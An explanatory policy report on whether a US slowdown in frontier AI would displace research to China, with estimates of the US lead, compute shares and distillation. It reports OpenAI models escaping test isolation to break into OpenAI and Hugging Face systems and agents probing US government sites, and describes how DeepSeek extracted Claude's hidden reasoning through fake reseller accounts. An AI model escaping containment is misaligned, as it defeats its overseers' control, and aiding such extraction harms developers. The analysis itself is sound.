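# Would a US Slowdown in Frontier AI Shift Research to Countries That Do Less Alignment Work?

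## What is the argument, and what kind of slowdown is it about?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. American companies, mainly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, lead that work, and Chinese companies are some months behind. During 2026, the heads of several American companies called for a slowdown. In this report, a slowdown means any deliberate reduction in the speed of frontier development, from a delay of weeks to a full halt. A common reply is that the work would continue in other countries, above all China, under developers who take less care to keep AI under human control. If so, an American slowdown would make the world less safe.

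Alignment is the research and practice of making AI systems do what people intend and stay under human control. AI safety also includes testing and preventing misuse. Compute is the processing power of the chips that train and run AI models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls compute the most important ingredient for developing frontier models, which is why much of this dispute is about chips.

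### The argument at its strongest

In January 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a version of this argument in *The Adolescence of Technology*, calling the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He wrote that the method for building powerful AI is simple, little more than the right combination of data and raw computation, so if one company does not build it, others will do so nearly as fast. He argued that if every company in the democratic countries stopped, by agreement or by law, authoritarian countries "would simply keep going", because the economic and military value is too great and nobody has a meaningful way to enforce a worldwide stop.

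So far this is an argument about who gets there first. It becomes an argument about safety if the builder's conduct also matters. Amodei (2026) made that point later in the year in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writing that the risk of losing control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can look inside it, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. Together, the two points make a serious objection to a slowdown. If careful developers slow down, less careful ones would reach the dangerous stage first, and not much later than the careful ones would have.

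Defenders of the argument could add that alignment researchers need strong models to study. Amodei has compared alignment work on the models of 2023 to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. If he is right, a country whose models fall behind loses its lead (the number of months before another country's model matches its best one) and also lacks the strong models its alignment researchers need.

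Even the January essay left some room for slowing. Amodei wanted democracies to deny authoritarian states chips and chipmaking equipment for a few years, then "spend" the resulting buffer on building AI more carefully. On that view, any slowdown should be judged by how long it lasts compared with the lead.

The argument also shifts between two different worries. Amodei's is mainly that an authoritarian state would hold the most powerful technology, while the safety objection is that foreign developers would do less alignment work. The first worry can be justified when the second is not, since a government could repress its own citizens and still be very strict about keeping control of its machines. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* criticizes Amodei's worry by pointing out that authoritarianism concerns how a country is run internally, and that the question to ask about a rival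 is whether it is aggressive. That is a fair point about war and coercion, but it does little to address the second worry, because a model that escapes control is dangerous whatever its government intended.

### Three ways for the work to end up abroad

Displacement happens when a slowdown at home causes frontier AI work to grow abroad. People who warn of it usually have one of three things in mind.

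- **Relocation.** Researchers, companies, money or data centres leave the country that slows down.
- **Overtaking.** Nobody moves. Rivals who were already at work abroad catch up with the leader, or pass it.
- **Loss of customers.** Users and businesses switch to foreign models, and revenue and influence go with them.

Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, gave a typical statement of the relocation argument in testimony to a US House committee. Clark (2025) warned that infrastructure for frontier training "could shift overseas", as solar panels and batteries had, and pointed out that the US share of world semiconductor production fell from 40% in 1990 to 12%. But he was arguing for strong export controls (the rules that restrict sales of advanced chips and chipmaking machines to China), and the danger he described came from their absence. The US government also didn't pause chipmaking during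 the three decades the chip figures cover. The figures show that a high-technology industry can leave the United States, but they provide very little evidence about whether a slowdown would make one leave.

Amodei's January argument is about overtaking, while the commentator Elliot Leavy worries about losing customers. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, noted that people had downloaded Qwen, a Chinese model, three billion times in six months, and that developing countries were quickly adopting Chinese AI. Qwen has open weights, which means its developer publishes the trained model's parameters for anyone to download, run and change.

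The distinction matters for safety because an American lab that moved abroad might well take its alignment researchers and testing habits with it, so relocation could shift a lot of work without making it much more careless. That reassurance doesn't apply if foreign labs overtake American ones, but overtaking takes time because the slowdown has to outlast the American lead. Customers can leave within weeks, but at first this shifts only revenue, which foreign labs would still have to turn into more frontier research.

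Who slows down matters just as much. If a single company slows, its American competitors gain first, because they are closer behind it than anyone in China. The argument fits best when the US government slows all American companies, because the gain then goes abroad. A slowdown across allied countries would rule out many of the places a lab might move to, but China could still overtake them. If the United States and China slowed together, most of the objection would no longer apply, leaving only concerns about cheating and third countries.

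### What has to be true

The argument goes through only if five things hold.

1. **The slowdown binds.** American developers really do less frontier work than they otherwise would.
2. **Others do not slow.** Foreign developers keep their pace, or speed up.
3. **Others have the means to continue.** They have enough chips, people and ideas to advance without American progress to follow or American models to copy.
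4. **Others do less alignment work.** The developers who gain ground are less careful than the ones who lose it.
5. **The net result is worse.** After counting whatever the slowdown gained, the world is in more danger than if nobody had slowed.

Rough arithmetic shows how the last of these depends on the others. Climate economists use "leakage rate" for the share of an activity, cut in one country, that reappears in others. Suppose the United States cuts one unit of risky frontier work, a share *L* of it reappears abroad, and each unit abroad is *k* times as dangerous as a unit at home. Total danger then rises only if *L* × *k* is greater than 1. If foreign work is twice as dangerous, a leakage rate above 50% makes the slowdown backfire, even though much of the work may not move. If foreign work is only a quarter more dangerous, leakage has to pass 80%, so the objection can fail even when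 some of the work does move. This arithmetic leaves out any benefit from the time gained, which is the whole purpose of slowing, and assumes that danger adds up smoothly, which it may not.

The five conditions are also in tension with each other. A very mild slowdown barely constrains American developers, so it displaces little research. If foreign developers rely heavily on American progress, an American slowdown slows them too. The United States also partly controls whether they have the means to continue, and Amodei's plan to withhold chips relies on that control.

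### The slowdowns so far

"Slowdown" has meant very different things, and the objection does not hit them all equally hard.

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published the best-known early proposal, an open letter whose signatories called on all AI labs to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No leading lab paused. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, still thinks the idea made little sense at the time, because the models were too weak for anyone to learn much from them in the extra months.

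On 28 July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a joint statement, as Stan (2026) reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. The statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has since grown to 1,171 signatories, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They wrote that leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They asked only for US government support for an international effort to develop tools the world could use to pace frontier development if it chose to. They did not ask any company to slow down on its own, and they acknowledged that each company and each country is under intense pressure not to.

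OpenAI then slowed down anyway, because of security concerns about its own models. During internal cybersecurity tests, its models had got around the controls meant to isolate them and broken into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 7 August, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was pausing some work because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in its coming Astra model. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave the break-in and the evidence about Astra as the company's two reasons for concern. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) described a pause in frontier training and a shift of resources towards safety.

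A second halt followed in September. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI would resume only once it was confident of additional safeguards, and that it expected to have to "hit pause" again. Days later the company also held back the release of a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The company's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026). The training pause lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). When OpenAI announced the restart later that month, it had barred internet access for frontier training, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

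An 11-day pause at one company is a poor test of whether a US slowdown would shift research to other countries. The pause was far shorter than any estimate of the American lead, and the company was repairing its own containment, which it might have done even if it had no intention of slowing the field.

The broadest plan is Amodei's, and it marks a real change from January. Amodei wrote in September that two things had convinced him that "we must slow the pace". One was the Hugging Face break-in. The other was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces their more capable successors; he thinks this has driven a drastic acceleration since about the summer. He calls his proposal pacing, and says that it does not mean halting training or technical progress. Companies would take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outsiders would confirm that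 they had. The plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee, much as bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks. Anthropic committed itself to this at once, whatever others did.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult and needs government support.
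- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

In November Amodei turned the plan into five principles for US legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. Under the speed limit, a developer would have to wait before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days. On pacing, ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) quotes him as wanting to block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety.

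Anthropic's own first steps are smaller. It delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in research on the capabilities of later ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) compared the 14 days with the 60 to 90 days and attributed the difference to pressure from investors and competition. According to Amodei, the training delay freed staff to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. Anthropic's shares, which had been trading for less than two weeks, rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. One day's trading proves little, but investors did not treat the delay as a disaster.

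Some who want a slowdown think all this is far too little. The mathematician Olle Häggström had earlier likened Amodei's plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 km/h in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), written after he read the November figures, changes the lower speed from 50 to 85 km/h. He makes an assumption he considers optimistic, that six more generations of Claude models separate the take-off of self-improvement from the most dangerous capabilities. Fourteen days for each would total twelve weeks.

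Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and that the American lead is nowhere near that long. Opponents of slowing use much the same premise, but Lifland draws the opposite conclusion. He thinks the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. He would have American developers resume only if those talks failed, and then as slowly as they could without losing to China.

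### "Slowing helps China"

Amodei still uses the China argument against anything stronger than pacing. In the November essay he called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", in part because authoritarian states must not build it first. As Mowshowitz (2026) summarizes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei reconciles this with his own proposals by arguing that the United States has other ways to hold China back, including three bills on chip controls that he supports, and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions.

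President Trump has used the same lead as a reason not to slow at all. In September 2026, the week he agreed with Xi Jinping to share information on AI dangers, Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". Condon quotes him as saying, "They want to stop our progress because we're leading China by a lot". In January 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's lead official on AI, had cited nearly the opposite as evidence, saying that the R1 model just released by the Chinese company DeepSeek showed how competitive the race was. He said that President Biden's order on AI, which Trump had revoked, "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same".

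These two pieces of evidence do not support the conclusion equally well. A close race, as Sacks described it, makes slowing risky because even a short delay could lose the lead. A large lead reduces that risk, so anyone who believes that America leads "by a lot" needs another reason to refuse a delay of a few months, for instance that the lead is worth having for its own sake, or that a first delay would make longer ones politically easier.

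Another weakness in Leavy's evidence is that people downloaded Qwen three billion times while no American slowdown was in force, so the figure measures the appeal of free Chinese models under ordinary competition. His better point is that rules requiring tests before release and an owner who can withdraw a model fit badly with open weights, since nobody can recall a model that anyone may copy. Such rules could leave the market for open models to China even if American frontier research did not slow at all.

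Washington's response has been mixed. Amodei says the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocates industry-wide steps similar to his embedded evaluators. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported that his November proposals met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Yet the month before, OpenAI, his largest competitor, had endorsed pacing in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, through joint action by the labs, government measures and international collaboration, with concrete proposals to follow.

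### The race story as lobbying

A different sort of answer is that the race with China is largely a story that suits the companies telling it. The fullest version is Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article that draws on a forthcoming academic paper. Much of its evidence concerns timing and money:

- In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, testifying to the Senate after a scandal over Facebook users' data, warned that restricting American work on things like facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors.
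- In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people across most tasks) and that OpenAI needed billions in public funding. One official later concluded that it was a sales pitch.
- In 2024 a website that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for told Californians that SB 1047, a state bill to require safety tests of powerful models before release, would let China take the lead.
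- OpenAI's submission on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan mentions China more than 30 times and brings it into every proposal, down to looser copyright rules for training data.
- Leading the Future, a political fund launched by OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz, raised over $100 million, partly to oppose policies that it said would help China gain superiority in AI.

This is good evidence that companies invoke China when regulation threatens them, and a reason to discount what they say about it, but a lobbyist's claim about Chinese developers may still be true. Companies have also used the China argument for opposite ends. Anthropic has used it to argue for tighter chip controls, while Nvidia, which sells the chips, maintains that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Amodei doesn't fit the critique neatly either, because he has pressed the China argument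 for years and is now asking for rules that would slow his own company. He acknowledges that opponents call this regulatory capture, meaning that a leading company shapes rules to suit itself.

Transformer's argument is stronger on China's conduct than on its motives. The AI+ Initiative, Beijing's most comprehensive AI plan, contains no reference to AGI or superintelligence and focuses on spreading AI through existing industries. The Chinese government has made no concerted move to centralise compute, which a state-led push for AGI would require. Zhipu AI, one of the Chinese companies that do say they want AGI, had raised around $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. This evidence bears on whether China is in the race that Washington describes. But even without racing, China could overtake a US that had stopped by continuing to develop AI, and Chinese companies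 were releasing new models throughout 2026.

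## How far ahead is the United States, and of whom?

If American developers slowed down, the time China needed to overtake them would depend first on how far behind it started. Estimates from 2026 put the American lead between a couple of weeks and nine months. Most of the disagreement comes from the choice of test. Broad, difficult tests mostly show a lead of four to nine months, while leaderboards based on which answer users prefer show a lead close to zero.

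### Counting a lead in months

A benchmark is a standard set of questions or tasks for testing AI models. Most benchmarks cover a single skill, and strong models soon solve nearly everything in them. Epoch AI, a research group, therefore combines the results of many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

The method comes from exam statistics. It assumes that each model has a single underlying level of capability, and that each benchmark has a difficulty, which is the capability at which a model would score 50%, and a slope, which is how steeply scores rise with capability. A computer then searches for the values that best predict all the known scores. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) points out that a model doesn't have to take every test, and that the result depends less on somebody's opinion of how much each test should count.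 GPT-4, from March 2023, scores about 126 on the resulting scale, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

Epoch converts the gap from points to months by taking the best Chinese score on a given day and finding when the best American score was last at or below it, treating scores within one point of each other as equal. In December 2025, for example, the best Chinese score was just over 145. OpenAI's o3 had passed that level in April with nearly 147, so China was more than eight months behind by the end of the year. The gap averaged seven months over the period since 2023. It was never shorter than four months, and it peaked at 14 in May 2024, just as a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. Every model at the top of the index in those three years came from the United States.

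With this method, the measured US lead grows by a day every day until a Chinese developer sets a new Chinese record, then drops all at once. The lead is therefore small just after a big Chinese release and large just before one, which explains many confusing headlines.

### The newest estimates

In April 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strongest Chinese model it had tested up to then. CAISI (2026) concluded that the model was about eight months behind the American frontier and roughly level with GPT-5. DeepSeek's own results had suggested a lag of about two months.

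Epoch AI's figures for the same spring are lower. Its May update reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. This is nearly a comparison of China with the United States, because almost all leading Chinese models have open weights and the leading American ones don't. The best Chinese model in April on Epoch's scores, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, was about five months behind. Part of the difference from CAISI's eight months may be that CAISI tested DeepSeek rather than Kimi.

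After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, many people decided that the race was over. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had beaten the newest American models at front-end coding (building the visible part of a website) on the Arena leaderboard. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute published a report, "China has caught up in frontier AI", and Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* put the remaining gap at a couple of weeks. Using the first independent test results, scaling01 calculated a preliminary ECI score of about 155.5 for K3, which placed it 4.4 to 5.3 months behind.

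The British and American governments then tested K3's hacking skills together. UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well below the leading American models:

- Given 41 recent flaws in the engine that runs code inside the Chrome browser, K3 never reached the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice. The most capable models managed it for 20 of the 41 on average.
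- In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 got to step 17 of 32 on average, and the best American models to between 28 and 29.
- K3 did complete the whole network attack once in ten attempts, and it beat GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model at hacking.

The testers called these results preliminary and did not convert them into a lag in months. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) quotes an estimate in months from the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute found that two Chinese open-weight models from earlier in the year performed like closed models released four to seven months before them, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. By October, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) put the best open-weight model's lag on cybersecurity at six to seven months.

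| Period | Source | Comparison | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to 2025 | Epoch AI | China and US, ECI | 7 on average (4 to 14) |
| January to May 2026 | Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, ECI | 4 on average |
| April 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, nine benchmarks | 8 |
| July 2026 | scaling01 | Kimi K3, ECI | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| July 2026 | scaling01 | Kimi K3, Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 |
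| October 2026 | Mantell and Stewart | Open-weight and closed models, cybersecurity | 6 to 7 |

American models have since improved quickly. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2 set a new ECI record of 174 on 9 November. Fable 5 had scored about 160 in June, so the frontier rose about 14 points in five months, after rising 10 in the previous ten months. Based on its July score, Kimi K3 would have been about nine months behind the frontier on the day Fable 5.2 came out. Chinese developers have released newer models since K3, including GLM-5.3, so nine months is best read as an upper limit on China's lag. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) also puts the gap at "up to nine months" and attributes the slippage partly to export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on a stronger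 model's outputs). Ten weeks earlier, *As the world debates the risks of AI* (Associated Press, 2026) had reported that China was closing the gap.

All these figures measure how long ago American models were as good as Chinese models are now. For planning a slowdown, a forecast of how long China will take to reach the current American level would be more useful. In July, scaling01 estimated that the two fastest-improving Chinese companies would match Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model announced in April, around the end of December. That would be nearly nine months after the announcement, with a plausible range of 6.6 to 12.5 months, so the forward-looking gap was considerably longer than the backward-looking one. Even this forecast assumes that American companies continue at full speed. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026)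 argue that the relevant gap for pacing is the one that would exist if American companies slowed down, because part of China's capability comes from the United States.

### Why Stanford calls the gap closed

The best-known opposing figure is an American lead of 2.7%, from Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, an annual survey of the field. In March 2026 the top American model, Claude Opus 4.6, led the best Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0, by that margin, with 1,503 points on a leaderboard that ranks models by which answers users prefer. Caixin Global's *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) says the Index found that the gap had "largely closed".

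That percentage is harder to interpret than it looks. A lead of 2.7% is about 40 points. Leaderboards of this kind use a scale like the Elo ratings in chess, on which a lead of *d* points means that the stronger side should win a share 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) of its contests. With a 40-point lead, users would prefer the American model's answer 56% of the time. The 2.7% figure also depends on where the scale starts, which is arbitrary. If the leaderboard subtracted 1,000 points from every model's score, the same 40-point lead would become 8%, with no change in the votes.

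The finding still shows that people asking everyday questions barely notice which country's model they are using. This matters a great deal for whether US companies would lose customers, but less for whether another country would overtake the United States, because a person comparing two short answers can't easily tell which model could work alone for two days or find a flaw in a browser.

Other reports of a closing gap also rely on differences in score. Bloomberg Intelligence, a research service, found a record-low gap of 6% in June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) was reporting about 3%. Such percentages shrink for two reasons. The weaker models may really be catching up, or the tests may be running out of hard questions,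 so that every good model scores close to 100%. CAISI's results for DeepSeek V4 Pro show how much the second reason can hide:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 (competition mathematics) | 96% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 (competition mathematics) | 99% | 96% |
| GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions) | 96% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 81% | 74% |
| ARC-AGI-2, non-public set (abstract puzzles) | 79% | 46% |
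| PortBench, non-public (moving programs to another language) | 78% | 44% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 71% | 32% |

The two models are roughly tied in the first three rows. Scores on the last three tests can still rise, and developers cannot easily train for two of those tests because the questions aren't public. Across all nine tests, CAISI estimated that GPT-5.5 had more than ten times DeepSeek's odds of solving a given task.

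Companies also choose which results to publish. Moonshot announced K3 with 35 benchmarks, 24 of which tested vision or work as an agent. scaling01 found none on hacking, biology or chemistry, and no serious mathematics. When Epoch ran its own difficult mathematics test, K3 did worse than an American model seven months older. CAISI avoided this problem by fixing its list of tests before it saw any results. It is an American government body and might favor reporting an American lead, but Epoch's independent figures also show China months behind.

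The lead varies by skill, though. In one of its best results, K3 matched the best American models at writing the low-level code that makes AI chips run efficiently, a skill that speeds up AI research.

The true US lead is longer than public models suggest because labs hold back finished models before release. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview from 24 February, and the company announced it on 7 April for limited use. The public got a model of about the same strength, Fable 5, only in June. For more than three months, comparisons of public models therefore set China's best against American models that were already out of date. Chinese companies presumably also hold finished models for a while, so only the difference between the American and Chinese delays adds to the lead. In scaling01's view, more thorough safety testing by American labs could add another month to it.

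A fair estimate of the American lead in late 2026 is four to nine months, and it is probably in the upper half of that range for long autonomous tasks and hacking. Those skills also raise the most concern about losing control of AI, so plans for a slowdown should focus on them rather than on chat leaderboards.

### What each country has to work with

Today's models reflect work that began months ago. Chips, money, electricity and people give some idea of where the lead will go next.

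The American advantage is largest in compute. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips, a ratio of about seven to one. Epoch's earlier count of large chip clusters, from May 2025, gave the United States about three-quarters and China 15%, or five to one. China's own production will not close this gap soon. Epoch expects Huawei, China's leading AI chipmaker, to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has about 7% of the capacity of the biggest American one.

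Smuggling is the main uncertainty. Epoch's middle estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts in total ended up in China. If the 10% figure for China's share missed all the smuggled chips, and they made up a third of China's total, its share would be about 15% and the American advantage would fall to about five to one. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* judged it unlikely that smuggling could supply the millions of chips China would need to narrow the gap much further.

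Investment is even more lopsided. Stanford counted $285.9 billion of private AI investment in the United States in 2025, 23 times China's total of about $12.4 billion. But that comparison leaves out a lot of Chinese money. *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (Chan 2026), testimony to a US House committee, reports that Alibaba alone plans to spend more than $53 billion on AI over three years. Stanford estimates that Chinese government funds contributed $184 billion between 2000 and 2023. Including such sums lowers the ratio, but the United States remains ahead because Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together plan to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. American companies also earn far more from AI, with OpenAI and Anthropic taking in about ten times as much as China's six leading AI firms.

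China has a wide lead over the United States in electricity. Chan reports that China added more than 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, and that over four years it has added as much capacity as the entire American grid has. Stanford estimates that AI data centres worldwide draw about 30 gigawatts. Most of the new Chinese capacity is solar and wind, which on average produce well below their maximum output, but it could still power far more chips than China can get. American developers can buy the chips but then have to wait for power. China's lead in electricity will therefore matter much more if it solves its chip shortage.

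China is also strong in research. Its share of the 100 most-cited AI papers rose from 33% in 2021 to 41% in 2024, and it leads in total publications, total citations and patents granted. The United States still leads in high-impact patents and produced 50 notable models in 2025, compared with China's 30. Chan notes that as many as half of the researchers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, were Chinese in 2022. This figure reflects the supply of Chinese talent but doesn't show which country benefits from it, because many Chinese researchers work in the United States. Paper counts also understate American labs' research, because those labs have largely stopped publishing their best methods.

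China has plenty of people and electricity but is short of chips and private capital. It has still stayed within months of the United States, which has at least five times as much compute, so the compute ratio is a poor guide to how far ahead the United States is in time.

### Everyone else

The United States and China account for nearly all the compute used to train frontier models, according to a chart by Dror Poleg that draws on Epoch's data up to August 2026. But a lab that wanted to leave the United States because of a slowdown would have other possible hosts besides China.

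Liu and Turobov's *AI supply chain country report* (2026) divides the AI supply chain into 137 elements and separates what happens on a country's territory from what companies headquartered there do anywhere. Swiss companies hold nine positions in the chain, but only one of those activities takes place in Switzerland. Vietnam hosts four activities, while its own companies account for one. Neither hosting an activity nor being home to the company behind it gives a government control by itself.

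The **United Kingdom** has the strongest claim to frontier research, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 on the ECI in October, three points below the top score. Epoch listed DeepMind under both countries in its 2025 data and under the United States alone in May 2026. Either choice is defensible, because some of the researchers are in Britain and the owner is American. If the US government restrained Google, the UK would keep a lot of expertise but would have to find a new owner and a new supply of compute for it.

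**France** has its own developer, Mistral. The company's Mistral Medium 3 scored about 135 on the ECI in May 2025, roughly level with an Anthropic model from the previous October. It trailed both the American frontier, then at nearly 147, and the best Chinese models, which were above 139. Mistral's score is now 18 months old and had a wide margin of error. France, Germany and Japan each had a marginal share of the world's large AI clusters at the time.

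**Canada**, **South Korea**, **Japan** and **Israel** have skilled researchers and engineers, but none produced a model that reached the top of Epoch's index between 2023 and 2025. South Korea and Japan matter more as suppliers. South Korean companies make most of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and Japanese companies supply chipmaking materials and machines, so both governments have some power to obstruct frontier work in other countries. Japan joined Washington's Pax Silica agreement on AI supply chains in December 2025. Al-Monitor's *Middle East allies sign US AI pact* (2026) describes Israel as also deepening cooperation with Washington, along with the United Arab Emirates and Qatar.

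The **United Arab Emirates** and **Saudi Arabia** have money and energy, and could probably house a very large data centre sooner than most of Europe. A war in Iran made building there less attractive in 2026. Epoch warned in April that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could slow data centre expansion and disrupt Gulf investment in AI. The larger obstacle is that the chips are American, and Washington can tighten its export rules again after loosening them. Varghese, in *UAE gets easier access to US AI chips*, reports that the UAE gained easier access in July, after Washington upgraded its status under those rules.

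None of these eight countries could carry on frontier work alone today, but they would have a better chance together. By Epoch's figures, about 18% of the world's AI compute is outside the United States and China. That is nearly twice China's share, and China has stayed within months of the frontier on its 10%. But that 18% is spread across many countries, and some of it belongs to American companies. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. In scaling01's opinion, Europe has the money and talent to compete but has not shown serious interest. An American halt lasting years might change that. In a halt of a few months, China is the only country close enough to overtake the United States, and other countries would mostly host American labs and chips.

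## Do rival developers depend on American progress?

China is only months behind despite its shortage of chips, perhaps partly because Chinese developers adopt American methods or train on American models' answers. In that case, an American slowdown would slow China too. If Chinese labs would have made the same progress alone, each month of American delay would shorten the American lead by a month.

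The newsletter mtslive, in *America First*, noted a tension between the popular claims that China will overtake the United States if the United States slows down and that Chinese models owe their progress to American ones. A lab that can only copy may catch up, but it would then have nothing left to copy. The newsletter calls this argument speculation, and whether it is right depends on how Chinese labs make progress.

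### Ideas, staff and stolen secrets

AI developers learn from each other's published research. In 2017 Google published the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models. The law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, point out that OpenAI, then a small lab, used the transformer to overtake Google. Less knowledge spreads this way now that American labs publish so little.

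A product release can teach competitors a lot, even if the developer explains nothing. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI revealed little about its methods, but everyone could see that the approach worked at scale. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares this to the four-minute mile. It also cites a small academic team that came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release.

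Imitators do lose some time. Epoch estimates that a lab might need three months to train a model with a competitor's new method, even if it understood the method on release day. The competitor would keep advancing in the meantime. During an American halt, American labs would not advance, but they would also stop showing other developers which ideas work.

American companies have also given away whole models. DeepSeek built some of the smaller versions of R1 on Llama, Meta's open-weight model. Meta has since moved towards closed models.

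Researchers who change jobs take methods with them, but this probably helps the United States more than China. Epoch estimates that junior research scientists earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions also stay there.

Theft could transfer much more at once, because stealing a model's weights gives the thief the entire model, even if its developer has decided not to release it. Arbel and Tokson consider AI companies' data centres easier targets than nuclear secrets, and think their security often couldn't keep out a capable state. They mention one known breach in which an intruder took proprietary data from a major AI company. The breach shows that the danger is real, but it is very little evidence that espionage explains China's progress so far. A company that slows down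 by holding back finished models still needs good security, because a rival that steals those models won't be delayed.

### How distillation works

Most of the argument in 2026 has been about distillation. In distillation, a developer writes or collects many prompts, sends them to a stronger "teacher" model, throws away the bad answers, and trains its own "student" model to predict the good ones word by word. A company that distils its own model can also use the teacher's internal calculations (Frontier Model Forum, *Adversarial Distillation*, 2026), but an outsider usually gets only text.

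The most useful text is the teacher model's reasoning, which American companies try to hide. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek got around this by asking Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against a marking scheme, and such grades can serve as the reward in reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error.

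Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so Chinese labs buy access from resellers who run large networks of fake accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the labs' prompts with ordinary customers' requests.

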